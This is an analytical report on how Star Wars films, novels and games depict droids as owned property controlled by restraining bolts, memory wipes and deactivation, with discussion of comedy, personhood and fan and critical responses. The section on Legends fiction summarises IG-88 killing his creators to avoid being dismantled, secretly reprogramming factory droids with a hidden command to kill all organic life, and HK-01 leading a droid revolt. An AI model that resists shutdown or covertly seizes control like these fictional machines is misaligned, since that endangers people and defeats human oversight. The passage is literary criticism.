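# Droid servitude in Star Wars and the comedy of machine liberation

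## What a droid is and how its owners control it

Droids are the robots of *Star Wars*, the science-fiction franchise that the American filmmaker George Lucas began in 1977. They repair starships, translate, treat the sick and fight wars, and many of them also bicker, panic and form friendships. Most have owners, who buy and sell them, fit them with devices that limit their movements, switch them off and erase their memories. Both the heroes and the villains of the films do these things. Critics have called the practice slavery since at least 2005. In the 2018 film *Solo*, a droid named L3-37 makes the same complaint and demands equal rights, which the film treats partly as comedy.

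The story takes place in a galaxy where humans and many alien species (organics, in the franchise's own word) live alongside machines. A Republic under the protection of the Jedi, an order of knights with supernatural powers, collapses into a dictatorship, the Galactic Empire, and a Rebel Alliance fights to bring the Empire down. Lucas filmed the rebellion first and the collapse afterwards, so the order of release differs from the order of events. Lucasfilm, the company behind the films and since 2012 a part of Disney, lists both orders in its *Star Wars Movies and Series Viewing Guide* (2025). This is the order of events:

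| Live-action films | Released | Period |
|---|---|---|
| *The Phantom Menace*, *Attack of the Clones*, *Revenge of the Sith* (the prequels) | 1999, 2002, 2005 | The Republic falls |
| *Solo* | 2018 | The Empire rules |
| *Rogue One* | 2016 | Rebels steal the plans of the Death Star, the Empire's great weapon |
| *A New Hope* (at first simply *Star Wars*), *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Return of the Jedi* (the original trilogy) | 1977, 1980, 1983 | The Rebels defeat the Empire |
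| *The Mandalorian and Grogu* | 2026 | The years after the Empire |
| *The Force Awakens*, *The Last Jedi*, *The Rise of Skywalker* (the sequels) | 2015, 2017, 2019 | A successor to the Empire rises and falls |

Television series fill many of the gaps. *The Clone Wars* (2008) is set mostly between the second and third prequels, *Andor* (2022) before *Rogue One*, and *The Mandalorian* (2019) after the original trilogy. A later release can also add to a droid's past, as with C-3PO, whom audiences met in 1977 but whose builder they did not learn of until 1999.

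For more than 35 years, novelists, comics writers and game designers added to the Star Wars films under licence, in what fans and publishers called the Expanded Universe. Lucas never felt bound by these stories. He limited the canon, meaning the events that every other story had to respect, to his six films and *The Clone Wars*. Lucasfilm redefined the canon on 25 April 2014, the date it gives in *Biggest Star Wars Moments of 2014*. Its announcement, *The Legendary Star Wars Expanded Universe Turns a New Page*, promised that all new stories would connect with one another. The company moved the older fiction to a separate label, Legends, to leave the makers of the sequels free to invent. Legends books stay in print and new writers may borrow from them, but they no longer establish what happened. The reasons that novelists gave before 2014 for erasing a droid's memory are therefore now outside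 the canon.

Six characters recur in this report. C-3PO is a protocol droid, a gold, man-shaped translator and etiquette expert who worries aloud. His companion R2-D2, who speaks in beeps and whistles, is an astromech, a small utility robot. Astromechs mainly maintain and repair starships, according to Lucasfilm's *Astromech Droid*. Luke Skywalker, a farm boy on the desert planet Tatooine, becomes a Jedi and the hero of the original trilogy. His father, Anakin Skywalker, also grows up on Tatooine, as a slave. He builds C-3PO to help his mother and later becomes the villain Darth Vader. Lando Calrissian is a smuggler and gambler who captains a fast freighter, the *Millennium Falcon*. He flies it with L3-37 as pilot droid, according to Lucasfilm's page *Lando Calrissian*. L3-37 built herself from astromech and protocol droid parts.

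### The word "droid"

"Droid" is short for "android", which comes from the Greek for "manlike", but *Star Wars* extended it to machines of any shape. The published script of the 1977 film, *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)* (1979), describes the droid R2-D2 as a "claw-armed tripod". Unlike "droid", the older word "robot" has a root that implies servitude, the Czech *robota*, or compulsory labour. Karel Čapek introduced the word in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), and according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* entry, the derivation suggests that he meant the play partly as a comment on slavery.

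The word *droid* predates Lucas. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *droid* entry is from *Robots of the World! Arise!*, a 1952 short story by the American writer Mari Wolf in the magazine *If*. The next is from the 1976 *Star Wars* novel. Joshua Stratton, a contributor to the dictionary, also found the word in an electronic copy of Lucas's second draft, from January 1975, and the editors are still looking for a paper copy to confirm it. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Wolf, Mari* entry, nobody has established whether Lucas knew Wolf's story. The same entry says Lucas copyrighted the word, but Lucasfilm has held a trademark on it since 1977, not a copyright.

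Wolf's story is a comedy about machine liberation. Don Morrison owns a uranium plant worked by three hundred androids, and one morning none of them turns up. His newest models are telepaths who learned to think by reading his mind, where they found the idea that Americans will never be slaves. As "genuine Made-in-Americans", they consider themselves free. They go through the nearby city calling the other machines out on strike, including "household Robs" and "commercial Droids". The word "droid" first appeared in this passing mention. Morrison thinks of sending the strikers to a laboratory that will erase their memories. Their leader, who has dropped the number 5A-37 and goes by Jerry, reads the thought and threatens to wreck the city.

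The strike collapses within a day. The machines were built for work and want nothing else, so they wander the streets, pulling down a wall and rebuilding it. Morrison has contributed to the collapse by spending the night thinking about how empty their freedom would be, so that the telepaths would overhear. Jerry leads his followers back to work under a contract that recognises them as men, and gives up the telepathy. Wolf mocks the rebels for most of the story but gives Jerry the last line, in which he asks Morrison where androids can register to vote, because the next day is voting day.

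### The means of control

A droid in *Star Wars* is property, and ownership decides who may use the other means of controlling it. The droid calls whoever holds it master. Farmers, smugglers, senators and rebel officers all own droids, and scavengers trade in them. A band of small, hooded scavengers called Jawas sells C-3PO and R2-D2 to Luke's uncle. An owner can also change a droid's body. Lucasfilm mentions without comment in *Willie (W1-LE)* that Lando owned an attendant droid for years and at some point moved its logic unit into a different model.

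A restraining bolt is a small cylinder that an owner attaches to a droid. Lucasfilm explains in *Restraining Bolt* that the device connects with the droid's systems and limits the droid to the behaviour its owner wants. The owner also has a "caller", a handheld unit that forces the droid to stop what it is doing and report to its master. In the 1977 film, Luke uses one to fetch C-3PO out of hiding, and the droid jumps up with a yell. A bolt restricts what a droid can do but doesn't change what it wants. R2-D2 still wants to deliver his message while wearing one, so he talks Luke into prising it off and leaves by nightfall. Lucas thought of that trick late, since it is missing from the earlier drafts discussed on the University of Illinois Library's *Script Context* page.

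A memory wipe goes deeper, erasing what a droid has learned and lived through and often the personality that grew with it. Owners order wipes to protect a secret or to break a droid's tie to somebody else. At the end of *Revenge of the Sith*, Senator Bail Organa orders a wipe for C-3PO because the droid has seen Anakin's fall and the birth of Anakin's children. According to Lucasfilm's biography, *C-3PO (See-Threepio)*, the droid had earlier served the Lars family on Tatooine, including the son, Owen. When Owen, who is Luke's uncle, buys C-3PO from the Jawas nineteen years after the wipe, the droid recites his qualifications to him as he would to a stranger.

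Deactivation means switching a droid off, temporarily or permanently. Droids sometimes deactivate themselves to rest. Owners deactivate them for convenience or as punishment. When C-3PO offers to take the blame for R2-D2's escape, Luke brightens and tells him that Owen would probably only deactivate him "for a day or so". Permanent deactivation goes by the gentler name "decommissioning". After the Clone Wars, the conflict that ends the Republic, the Empire does this to the defeated side's droid army by dropping it in pieces into molten liquid. In *Droid decommissioning facility*, Lucasfilm corrects the euphemism with the bracketed words "or rather destroyed".

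Makers, owners and captors reprogram droids to change what they are able or inclined to do. Unlike a restraining bolt, which a droid may strain against, reprogramming may remove the droid's wish to resist. In Legends, the gangster Jabba the Hutt turns 4-LOM, a protocol droid, into a bounty hunter by upgrading its programming.

Droids can also be excluded from public places, which requires no technology. In the 1977 film, a bartender serves many kinds of aliens, several of them criminals, but turns away C-3PO and R2-D2, who wait outside. Strangers impose this exclusion on droids as a class, whereas the other measures come from owners who have some use for the particular droid.

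### Feeling, personhood and the judgement of the story

People who argue about droid servitude tend to conflate whether droids feel, whether they are persons, and whether the story treats their condition as wrong. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The word "sentience" causes much of the confusion because it has two meanings. Philosophers use it for the capacity to feel, especially pleasure and pain. In *Star Wars*, and in much of the writing about it, a "sentient" droid is one that reasons and is aware of itself. The claim that most droids lack sentience may therefore mean that they feel no pain, or only that they don't think independently. The films' evidence for feeling is behaviour, as when C-3PO pleads, flinches and complains of suffering. The stage directions in *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)* also describe the two droids in their escape pod as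 "terrified", which a sceptic cannot put down to C-3PO's theatrical manner. This is decent evidence of how Lucas wanted the scene to play, but thin evidence for any theory of machine minds. No better kind exists, because a droid has whatever inner life its writers give it, and they have not all given droids the same one.

Personhood asks for more than feeling. A person, in the usual philosophical sense, can reason, has some idea of itself as lasting through time, and can make claims on others. A mouse feels pain and on most accounts is no person. Wolf's Jerry comes close to the opposite case: he rests his claim to be a man on reason and speech, and Morrison, who grants it, thinks of him as having a man's brain without the emotions. (Wolf does not keep this up. Jerry sighs and pleads like anybody else.)

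Memory wipes make it hard to say whether a droid remains the same person. If memories and character make a person, then a wipe may end one person and leave the body free for another. In *The Rise of Skywalker*, C-3PO reluctantly accepts an erasure so that his friends can read an inscription his programming forbids him to translate. R2-D2 later restores C-3PO's memories from a copy, and their friends carry on as if C-3PO had only been away. Characters also disagree about a droid's standing, and their pronouns show it. At dinner in the 1977 film, Luke's uncle says of R2-D2 that he wants "its memory flushed", and Luke asks what happens if the old owner comes looking for "him".

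Both questions bear on moral status, which a being has if how it is treated matters for the being's own sake. Many philosophers hold that the capacity to feel is enough for some moral status. If so, tormenting a droid that can feel would wrong it, even if it isn't a person. L3-37's cause, droid rights, goes further by claiming for droids the rights of other thinking beings, and that larger claim relies on droids being persons.

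A film can show a creature in distress and still invite the audience to laugh at it, so a droid's distress on screen doesn't settle how the story judges its treatment. Lucasfilm's reference pages are inconsistent about whether droids are slaves. *L3-37* calls the droids of a mining colony "enslaved" and describes the revolt L3-37 starts there as her true calling. C-3PO's biography describes only Anakin, the boy who built him, as a slave. C-3PO himself "serves" one master after another, and R2-D2 finds the order to wipe his friend's mind "just a little humorous". Web copy is weak evidence of anyone's considered view, and the mine is a crueller place than a senator's household. But the droids in both are property, and C-3PO's owner could sell him to the mine.

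## The first three films, 1977 to 1983: two machines bought and sold

### From two peasants to two machines

C-3PO and R2-D2 derive from two human characters, the peasants Tahei and Matashichi in *The Hidden Fortress* (1958), by the Japanese director Akira Kurosawa. In the film, a general smuggles a princess and her clan's gold through enemy country during a civil war. Kurosawa shows much of the journey through the two peasants, who are greedy and quarrelsome and stumble into it. According to SlashFilm's *‘Star Wars’ Owes a Great Debt to Akira Kurosawa’s ‘The Hidden Fortress’*, Lucas called this choice of viewpoint the strongest influence on *Star Wars* in a 2001 interview with the Criterion Collection, a publisher of classic films. Upworthy's *‘The Hidden Fortress’* quotes him more fully, saying that he followed Kurosawa in seeing events through the "two lowliest characters", who in his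 film are the droids.

Lucas took a year to turn the pair into machines. *The Development of Star Wars as Seen Through the Scripts* (Helander, 1997) traces the change draft by draft. In the first outline, from May 1973, the two are bickering Imperial bureaucrats who flee a space fortress and crash on a planet, where the general captures them. They plan to steal the princess's cargo of spice. Aliens capture them along with her and sell all three to Imperial troops, so Lucas had the pair sold before he made them robots. At the end, the rebels reward them and they stagger off drunk.

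In the rough draft of May 1974, R2-D2 and C-3PO are construction robots named Artwo Detwo and See Threepio. Both can talk, and they mostly trade insults. In the second draft, of January 1975, they are called "droids" and have an owner, a message to deliver and a run-in with Jawas. C-3PO is also a gunner in the final battle, and he and a human comrade fire the shots that destroy the Death Star. Lucas dropped R2-D2's speech and C-3PO's role as a gunner before filming.

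The pair had also lost their greed, which mattered more to the plot. Kurosawa's general controls the peasants by exploiting their greed, according to Criterion's *The Hidden Fortress*, and they end up with a pittance. Droids can't be bribed with gold, so ownership drives their plot instead, along with R2-D2's own mission. According to BFI's *How Star Wars conquered cinema with help from The Hidden Fortress*, both pairs split up and meet again as captives in the first ten minutes of their films. The peasants escape, but the droids are sold. Criterion finds no class critique in Kurosawa's film, although its picture of rank is complex, so the comic view from below that Lucas borrowed did not include an argument against the people above.

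### The 1977 film

From the start, C-3PO worries about what will happen to him as captured property. While Imperial troops board Princess Leia's ship, he predicts that they will send him and R2-D2 to the spice mines of Kessel or smash them up. R2-D2, carrying the stolen plans, gets him into an escape pod. An Imperial captain tells his crew not to fire on it because there are no life forms aboard. Lucas shows this decision from the Imperial side, then cuts to the droids looking back at the ship. The joke makes fun of the Empire, which loses the plans because an officer doesn't count machines as passengers. Nobody objects to this slight, and it saves the droids. When stormtroopers find the pod in the desert, one reports that "someone" was in it, then another picks up a piece of metal and concludes that it was droids.

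Lucas films the capture of R2-D2 from the droid's side. R2-D2 trundles alone through a darkening canyon while small figures watch him from the rocks, and a ray knocks him flat. *The Life of Droids* (Gibbons, Denton and Yu, 2025) describes the shower of sparks, the droid's scream, the fitting of the restraining bolt, and the tube that sucks R2-D2 up into the Jawas' vehicle. Inside, droids shake and beep among the parts of other droids, and no one but the captives protests. Lucas labels the place a "prison area" in *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)*. R2-D2's topple and C-3PO's delight at finding him are somewhat comic, but Lucas mostly plays the sequence for suspense and pity.

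The viewpoint shifts at the sale, where the film's audience first meets Luke, the hero, as he helps his uncle Owen choose machines. The published script introduces him earlier, in several scenes with his friends that Lucas shot and then cut. Owen has no use for a protocol droid, so C-3PO hurriedly lists his other skills, like a man talking his way into a job, until Owen tells him to shut up. The scene gets its laugh from his reply, "Shutting up, sir." Owen picks him and a red astromech, leaving R2-D2 behind. In the script, R2-D2 tries to follow his friend and a Jawa zaps him with a control box. Then the red droid's head blows open, and C-3PO recommends R2-D2 as a bargain. The two stay together because of a faulty part, since none of the humans objects to separating them or has noticed that they are friends.

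Luke is a kind owner. He tells C-3PO to drop the "sir" and gets "sir Luke" instead. He takes off R2-D2's bolt because he wants to see the rest of Leia's recorded message and thinks the droid is too small to run away. Lucas keeps the attention on Luke as he gazes at the hologram, and the joke is on him when the image vanishes as soon as the bolt comes off. Nobody treats the removal as a liberation. In a quieter moment later in the script, at the home of the old Jedi Obi-Wan "Ben" Kenobi, Luke has repaired C-3PO after a fall and starts to refit his bolt. The droid looks at him nervously, and Luke reconsiders and puts the bolt on the table. Neither mentions it, and Kenobi goes on to talk about Luke's father.

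Over dinner, with both droids out of the room, Owen orders R2-D2's memory erased. He has just heard Kenobi's name and wants to keep Luke from learning more. The film plays the scene seriously, and the camera stays with the family. Luke objects only that the droid may belong to somebody else. Owen answers that it belongs to them now, and they then argue about whether Luke can leave the farm. The audience has reason to fear the wipe because it would destroy the message, but nobody at the table considers what it would do to R2-D2.

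R2-D2 leaves before anyone can carry out the order. Luke finds C-3PO hiding in the garage. The droid says it wasn't his fault, begs Luke not to deactivate him and blames R2-D2. This is funny because he informs on his friend so quickly. Luke ignores the plea and runs outside to look for R2-D2. The next day's conversation about deactivating C-3PO "for a day or so" is in the published script but not in the film. According to the University of Illinois Library's *Longer Search for R2-D2*, Lucas dropped it only because the projected background behind the moving vehicle looked false, so the cut isn't evidence that he had second thoughts about Luke's casual tone.

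When Luke and C-3PO catch up with R2-D2, C-3PO takes the owner's side. He reminds his friend that Luke is his "rightful owner" and suggests switching off "the little fugitive" for the trip home, but Luke refuses. R2-D2 has also appealed to ownership, by telling Luke that he is Kenobi's property. When Kenobi hears this, he can't remember ever owning a droid.

In the spaceport of Mos Eisley, Kenobi tells a suspicious stormtrooper that the droids are for sale, which is a plausible bluff. When the party enters the cantina, the bartender shouts that he doesn't serve "their kind". Lucas keeps the focus on Luke, who is nervous and out of place and at first doesn't understand whom the bartender means. Several customers glare at him. Luke pats C-3PO on the shoulder and asks him to wait outside because he doesn't want any trouble, and the joke is that C-3PO heartily agrees. Luke doesn't argue with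 the bartender, and Kenobi is busy at the bar. A few minutes later Kenobi cuts down a man's companions with his lightsaber, and no one makes him leave. Lucas later spoke of discrimination in connection with droids, but in 1977 he gave the matter less than a minute before moving on to the fight.

The film treats the droids more seriously at the end. Enemy fire hits R2-D2 during the attack on the Death Star, and he comes back a smoking wreck. C-3PO begs the mechanics to repair him and offers his own circuits and gears. No one laughs at him, and Luke says that R2-D2 will be all right. The closing ceremony is also borrowed from Kurosawa. Leia gives medals to Luke and to Han Solo, the smuggler who now captains the *Millennium Falcon*, while the droids stand to one side, freshly polished. They receive no reward, though the peasants and the bureaucrats did.

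### *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Return of the Jedi*

In the second film, directed by Irvin Kershner, the threat of deactivation becomes a joke. C-3PO is arguing for surrender aboard the *Falcon* when Leia switches him off mid-sentence, and Han thanks her. Later, in a city in the clouds, C-3PO walks in on hidden stormtroopers, who blast him to pieces. Han's huge, furry co-pilot, Chewbacca, finds the parts in a scrap room, where workers are tossing them about on their way to a furnace. He takes them back by force, which is the most direct objection anyone in the trilogy makes to the treatment of a droid. Kershner then plays the repair as comedy. Chewbacca puts the head on backwards, and C-3PO complains about it from a net on Chewbacca's back.

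*Return of the Jedi*, directed by Richard Marquand, opens with Luke giving both droids to Jabba the Hutt, who is holding Han prisoner. In the script reproduced in the University of Pennsylvania's *In Jabba the Hutt's Throne Room*, Luke's recorded hologram offers them as a gift and promises that both are hardworking. The scene makes a joke of this betrayal, and only C-3PO objects. Marquand keeps him in view to show his reaction. C-3PO decides that R2-D2 must be playing the wrong message, and then, on the way to the dungeon, wonders whether Luke was unhappy with his work.

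The gift is a trick. R2-D2 has Luke's lightsaber hidden in his dome and is waiting for a signal to launch it. Evidently R2-D2 knows the plan and C-3PO doesn't, so Luke has put C-3PO in danger without asking him. The danger is real, since Jabba has disintegrated his last interpreter. When Luke arrives at the palace, C-3PO announces that his master has come to rescue him. Luke asks Jabba for Han and Chewbacca and doesn't mention the droids. But during the escape he tells his friends not to leave the droids behind, and they haul the two out of the sand with magnets.

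The cruellest droid scene of the trilogy comes between the gift and the rescue. The stage directions in the University of Pennsylvania's *C3PO in the Boiler Room* describe a rack pulling the legs off a screaming "baby work droid" and a second droid hung upside down with smoking irons pressed to its feet. The supervisor, EV-9D9, is also a droid. She interviews C-3PO like an impatient personnel officer, assigns him to Jabba as an interpreter and has a guard fit him with a restraining bolt. The camerawork encourages sympathy for the newcomers, who cringe, and the only protest is R2-D2's angry beeping. The scene is partly a macabre gag, because branding a walking box is absurd, but the screams are not funny.

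Viewers are plainly meant to find this wicked. Jabba also keeps a dancer in chains and later chains Leia, who strangles him with her own chain. Yet R2-D2 and C-3PO wore the same kind of bolt on the Lars farm, where it was ordinary equipment. Lucasfilm's page *EV-9D9* attributes the supervisor's pleasure in torment to a quirk in her programming, which makes the cruelty one machine's defect. The film condemns EV-9D9 and Jabba, but not the trade that supplied them with droids or Luke, who gave R2-D2 and C-3PO to Jabba as a gift.

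C-3PO has power over his owners only once in the trilogy, for a few scenes, and it embarrasses him. The Ewoks, small forest dwellers, take him for a god and prepare to cook his companions in his honour. He protests that his programming doesn't allow him to impersonate a deity. When the Ewoks ignore his orders to free the prisoners, Luke has him threaten them with magic and secretly lifts his throne into the air, which terrifies C-3PO as much as the Ewoks.

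### The timid servant and the stubborn one

C-3PO is usually right to be afraid. He expects the Jawas to melt him down, and their vehicle is full of dismembered droids. He says he will regret getting into the escape pod, and within a day or so a scrap dealer has sold him. At Jabba's palace he declares that they are doomed and soon learns what happened to his predecessor. The writers make his fear sound like fussing by giving him the same tone for everything. In the desert he laments that droids seem made to suffer, and a moment later he complains about his stiff joints. R2-D2 answers his warnings with a rude noise and ignores them. This gets the adventure moving, and because the two usually survive, C-3PO looks foolish. Jennings (2026), in *David Fincher Might Be On To Something With His Star Wars Pitch*, adds that other characters are always belittling C-3PO or telling him to shut up.

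Lucas wrote C-3PO as something of a con man and wanted him to have an oily American voice, like a used-car dealer's, as he recalls in the University of Illinois Library's *Dialogue Adjustments*. But Anthony Daniels, the English actor inside the suit, had been playing "a kind of English butler" who exists to look after people and make them happy. Lucas tested thirty other voices and kept Daniels's. A con man would have had interests of his own that could conflict with his owner's. C-3PO's eagerness to serve, which makes his condition easy to laugh at, comes partly from a casting decision. Daniels also likened C-3PO and R2-D2 to Laurel and Hardy, who, unlike the droids, had no owner.

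The French philosopher Henri Bergson offered a theory of such comedy in *Laughter* (1900). He held that people are funny when they behave like machines, sticking to a habit when life calls for flexibility. He called this "something mechanical encrusted on the living". His examples include a man who trips because he keeps walking when he should have stepped aside, and an official who applies rules to a situation they don't fit. He thought groups use laughter to punish such rigidity and shame their members out of it.

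Bergson's theory fits C-3PO surprisingly well, given that he is already a machine. He wishes Jabba's court a good morning, and he starts reciting his qualifications to EV-9D9 in a torture chamber. He is keeping up a butler's habits where they are useless, which would be just as funny in a human butler. Bergson also argued that we laugh only at what is human or reminds us of it, so an animal is comic when we catch a human expression in it. On that view, an audience that laughs at C-3PO's manners has already taken him for a sort of person. The theory explains R2-D2's comedy less well. He has a machine's body, but he lies, sulks and changes his plans, while the humans around him are slow to adapt.

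Bergson also wrote that laughter needs a "momentary anesthesia of the heart", since pity spoils a joke. A droid's body makes pity easier to suspend, because the audience knows that someone will mend C-3PO when he loses an arm or has his head put on backwards. Gibbons and colleagues object that the filmmakers stage droid suffering as comedy in every story, and that the pantomime removes any sympathy and may numb viewers to the suffering. This is a fair account of most of what happens to C-3PO, but less so of R2-D2's capture or his injury over the Death Star, which Lucas treats seriously. Even in the torture room, Marquand relies on the audience feeling something for the victims, since the scene wouldn't otherwise make Jabba's palace more frightening.

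Many viewers in 1977 saw the droids as the heroes' friends. Roger Ebert, who reviewed the film for the *Chicago Sun-Times*, compared them to Dorothy's companions in *The Wizard of Oz*, who are nobody's property. Lioi (2017), in *Waiting for R2D2*, remembers seeing the film that summer as a fourth-grader. Luke bored him, and R2-D2 became his hero. Forty years later, as a teacher, he was asking students whether they found it odd that two such clever beings "get treated as children and property". He doesn't report having asked this as a boy.

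### David Fincher's two slaves

David Fincher, the director of *Seven* and *Fight Club*, wanted to build a film on that question. In November 2026 he described on the podcast *Happy Sad Confused* a conversation he once had with Kathleen Kennedy, then the president of Lucasfilm. He said he had always been interested in the relationship between C-3PO and R2-D2, who "were essentially slaves who would bear witness to the folly of man". Jawas capture and sell them, and they watch the Skywalker family's story from its edges. *David Fincher's Rejected Star Wars Movie Pitch Centered On Two Characters* (Scott, 2026) dates the conversation to before Disney bought Lucasfilm in 2012, and notes that by Fincher's own account he had only a rough idea and not a full pitch.

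Fincher had already said much the same by 2014, when FilmBuffOnline's *How David Fincher Almost Directed STAR WARS VII* reprinted his remarks to *Total Film* about the film that became *The Force Awakens*. He called *Star Wars* the story of two slaves who pass from owner to owner and witness their masters' folly. According to The Independent's *Star Wars 7*, he thought the theme was present in the first two films but "kind of gone by Return Of The Jedi".

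Fincher is right about the opening of the 1977 film, which follows the droids until Luke's uncle buys them. After that, Lucas mostly leaves their point of view, although he later spoke of telling the story through the two lowliest characters. Fincher also credits C-3PO with understanding how evil the Empire was, but that moral judgement is harder to find in the film. C-3PO mentions the Rebellion to Luke mainly to explain how he came to be in Luke's service, and it is R2-D2 who takes risks for the rebels.

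He is more doubtful about the third film. *Return of the Jedi* shows the droids in harsher bondage than the other two films do, and it has the trilogy's only scene where a droid tells the story himself. In the 1977 film, C-3PO tells Luke that he is not very good at telling stories. In the Ewok village, he enthralls the whole tribe with the story of the war, complete with sound effects. He tells it as a tale of his masters' heroism, and it persuades the Ewoks to fight for them.

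## Novels, comics and games, 1985 to 2017: reasons for the memory wipe and stories of revolt

In the 1977 film, Owen orders a memory wipe to bury a secret, and nobody explains why other owners might want one. Writers of tie-in fiction needed an explanation because they followed droids through whole novels and games. One of them, the American novelist Michael Reaves, started with the two most famous droids, C-3PO and R2-D2. He co-wrote an episode of *Droids* (1985), a cartoon in which the pair pass from master to master, according to the fan encyclopedia entry *Michael Reaves* (Archivum). By 1999 the franchise had enough droids to fill a 200-page handbook, *Star Wars: The Essential Guide to Droids* (Wallace, Hughes and Vigil, 1999). It opens with a guide to manufacturers and then goes through astromech, protocol and medical models, like a dealer's catalogue. The cartoon and the handbook are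 both now Legends.

### Why owners wipe their droids

The usual explanation for memory wipes is that experience can make droids harder to command. A new droid has only its factory programming, but as it works it picks up habits, preferences and ideas of its own, so its owner erases its memory from time to time. According to the rules of the *Saga Edition* role-playing game (2007, Legends), as reproduced on the Star Wars Saga Edition Wiki, the main purpose of a wipe is to "eradicate personality quirks that distinguish an independent droid". A wipe removes one level of acquired ability per minute, so a protocol droid that has spent years gaining four levels as a scoundrel becomes a basic model again in four minutes. Wipes don't affect the core programming that makes droids obey, though a droid with a good enough processor can get around it by interpreting orders creatively.

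Canon writers kept this explanation and added secrecy as a second. According to Archivum's *Memory wipe*, the Empire wipes its droids often to stop them from forming ideas of their own. During the Clone Wars, the Republic wipes its astromechs after every mission in case the enemy captures them. Anakin annoys his superiors by ignoring this rule for R2-D2. Secrecy implies nothing about a droid's mind, since an officer might burn a notebook for the same reason, but the Republic doesn't erase its human officers' memories after each mission, even though they know secrets too.

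Some novelists showed what owners lose by it. In Timothy Zahn's books of the early 1990s, Luke refuses to have R2-D2 wiped, and the droid and Luke's fighter come to work together so closely that the mechanics need R2-D2 to read the ship's diagnostics. An unwiped droid also gets better at guessing what its master wants. In the *X-Wing* novels, which began in 1996, Luke's fellow pilot Wedge Antilles has his astromech wiped because it screams in battle and he can't concentrate. Wedge is one of the heroes. (Both sets of novels are Legends.)

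The *Saga Edition* rules describe memory wipes as removing quirks that a droid already has, and add that intelligent droids find the procedure "frightful and ghoulish". These droids dread losing their memories, so they already have selves to lose. An owner would have a respectable defence if the writers had described wipes as frequent enough to keep a personality from forming, because then nobody would be lost. Looper's *Star Wars Needs To Address Its Biggest Droid Problem* points out that the novels often narrate a droid's thoughts from the inside, and suggests that the philosopher John Locke, who tied a person's identity to consciousness of the past, would have called a wipe a kind of death.

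The explanation therefore gives owners a motive for wiping droids but does little to excuse it. They do it because a droid that isn't wiped becomes someone who may not want to obey, which is close to what the critics say. Under the *Saga Edition* rules, when a player takes the part of a droid, the person running the game should stop the droid's owner from giving unreasonable orders, and everyone should treat the droid like any other player's character. Otherwise, being treated as property would spoil the game for the person playing the droid.

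### IG-88 and the revolt of the machines

IG-88 is a bounty hunter droid who appears in the background of one scene in *The Empire Strikes Back* and never speaks. Kevin J. Anderson gave him a mind in the opening story of *Tales of the Bounty Hunters* (Anderson, Bell and colleagues, 2011), an anthology first published in 1996 and now part of Legends. IG-88 wakes in a laboratory and asks who he is, where he is and why he is there. Within five seconds he has read his own design files, decided that he resents taking orders from "inferior biological beings", and reached Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

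The engineers are already screaming. Their manager sees "a chain-reaction of sentience" in IG-88's brain and wants him destroyed and dismantled so that they can find the flaw. IG-88 reasons from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" that he must endure and that he must act to survive, and his assassin programming gives him the means. He has hurt nobody so far, and his makers have decided to kill him for becoming aware, so readers may well side with him.

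In the rest of Anderson's plot, according to Archivum's *Therefore I Am*, IG-88 kills the laboratory staff, copies himself into three identical bodies and takes over Mechis III, a planet of droid factories, by reprogramming its droids to overthrow their human supervisors. The factories keep filling orders, but every droid they ship carries a hidden instruction to kill all organic life on command. One of the copies joins the hunt for Han Solo to draw attention away from the base, and discovers the plans of the second Death Star. The original IG-88 then installs himself in that station's computer, and the rebels blow up the station without knowing he is there.

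IG-88 reprograms the other droids, as any owner might, without asking whether they want a revolution, so they change masters without becoming free. *The Old Republic*, an online game from 2011 set thousands of years before the films, has a similar revolt. In Jedipedia's *Galactic History 43*, which reproduces a text from the game, an assassin droid called HK-01 reprograms thousands of others to rise against their masters and conquers several planets. Jedi trace his signal and destroy him, and the droids return to their original programming. The text mentions the Republic's relief but not what the droids thought of either change. By contrast, Jerry in Mari Wolf's 1952 story calls the other machines out on strike.

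### I-5YQ, the partner

Reaves got the idea for I-5YQ, or I-Five, from the cantina scene in the 1977 film. He told the fan site TheForce.Net, in *The Last Jedi Co-Author Michael Reaves* (Eric, 2013), that he woke up one day with the scene playing in his head and wondered how it would go with a "smart-ass droid who refused to cooperate". He was writing *Darth Maul: Shadow Hunter* (2001) and needed someone for his hero, Lorn Pavan, to talk to. He saw "comedy gold" in people who couldn't understand that this droid would not put up with being treated as a toaster, and he liked that the comedy could turn serious at any moment.

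Archivum's *I-5YQ* follows the droid through Reaves's Legends novels. His first owners use him to mind their children, who order him to jump off the roof to see how high he will bounce. Lorn, an information dealer, then buys him, disables the "creative dampeners" that limit his thinking, and makes him a business partner. They are equals until Lorn sets out to avenge a dead companion against an enemy who is certain to kill him. He switches I-Five off to keep him from coming along. Lorn means it kindly, but he couldn't have ended an argument with a human partner that way. He leaves I-Five with an acquaintance, Tuden Sal, who is supposed to deliver him to the Jedi. With Lorn dead, Sal, who has wanted the droid for years, wipes his memory and keeps him, then later sells him to a smuggler.

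Reaves used the memory wipe to save I-Five. He told Eric that killing everyone would have been too depressing, and that a wiped droid might come back. I-Five returns as a field hospital assistant in the two *MedStar* novels (2004), which Reaves wrote with Steve Perry. He gets electronically drunk and slowly recovers his memories, including a promise to look after Lorn's son. Writers who want a droid back can always decide that its wipe was incomplete, so in practice a wipe is a less final death than it would be on Locke's view.

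In a 2004 interview included in *Two interviews with Michael Reaves*, Liptak asked Reaves whether I-Five could be called a sentient or a person. Reaves said yes, and that one of the book's main points was that it is "chauvinistic" to refuse to call droids and clones sentient beings. The second novel mentions a test for sentience, modelled on the one that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A droid is sentient if someone talking to it over an intercom can't tell from its answers that it is a machine. R2-D2, who only beeps, would fail. The test is for sentience in the franchise's sense and has little to do with whether a droid can suffer.

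I-Five makes a better case through his actions. In the later *Coruscant Nights* novels, Sal wants to use him to assassinate the Emperor. I-Five hears out his friends, then chooses to do it. The plan requires stripping him down to basic programming and restoring his personality near the target, and Lorn's son worries about what this will do to the droid's soul. Reaves also gave I-Five a faint presence in the Force, the energy that Jedi draw on, although droids have no connection to it under the *Saga Edition* rules. Readers could take this as proof of a soul, but Reaves told Eric that it was just a plot point.

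### HK-47, Triple-Zero and BT-1

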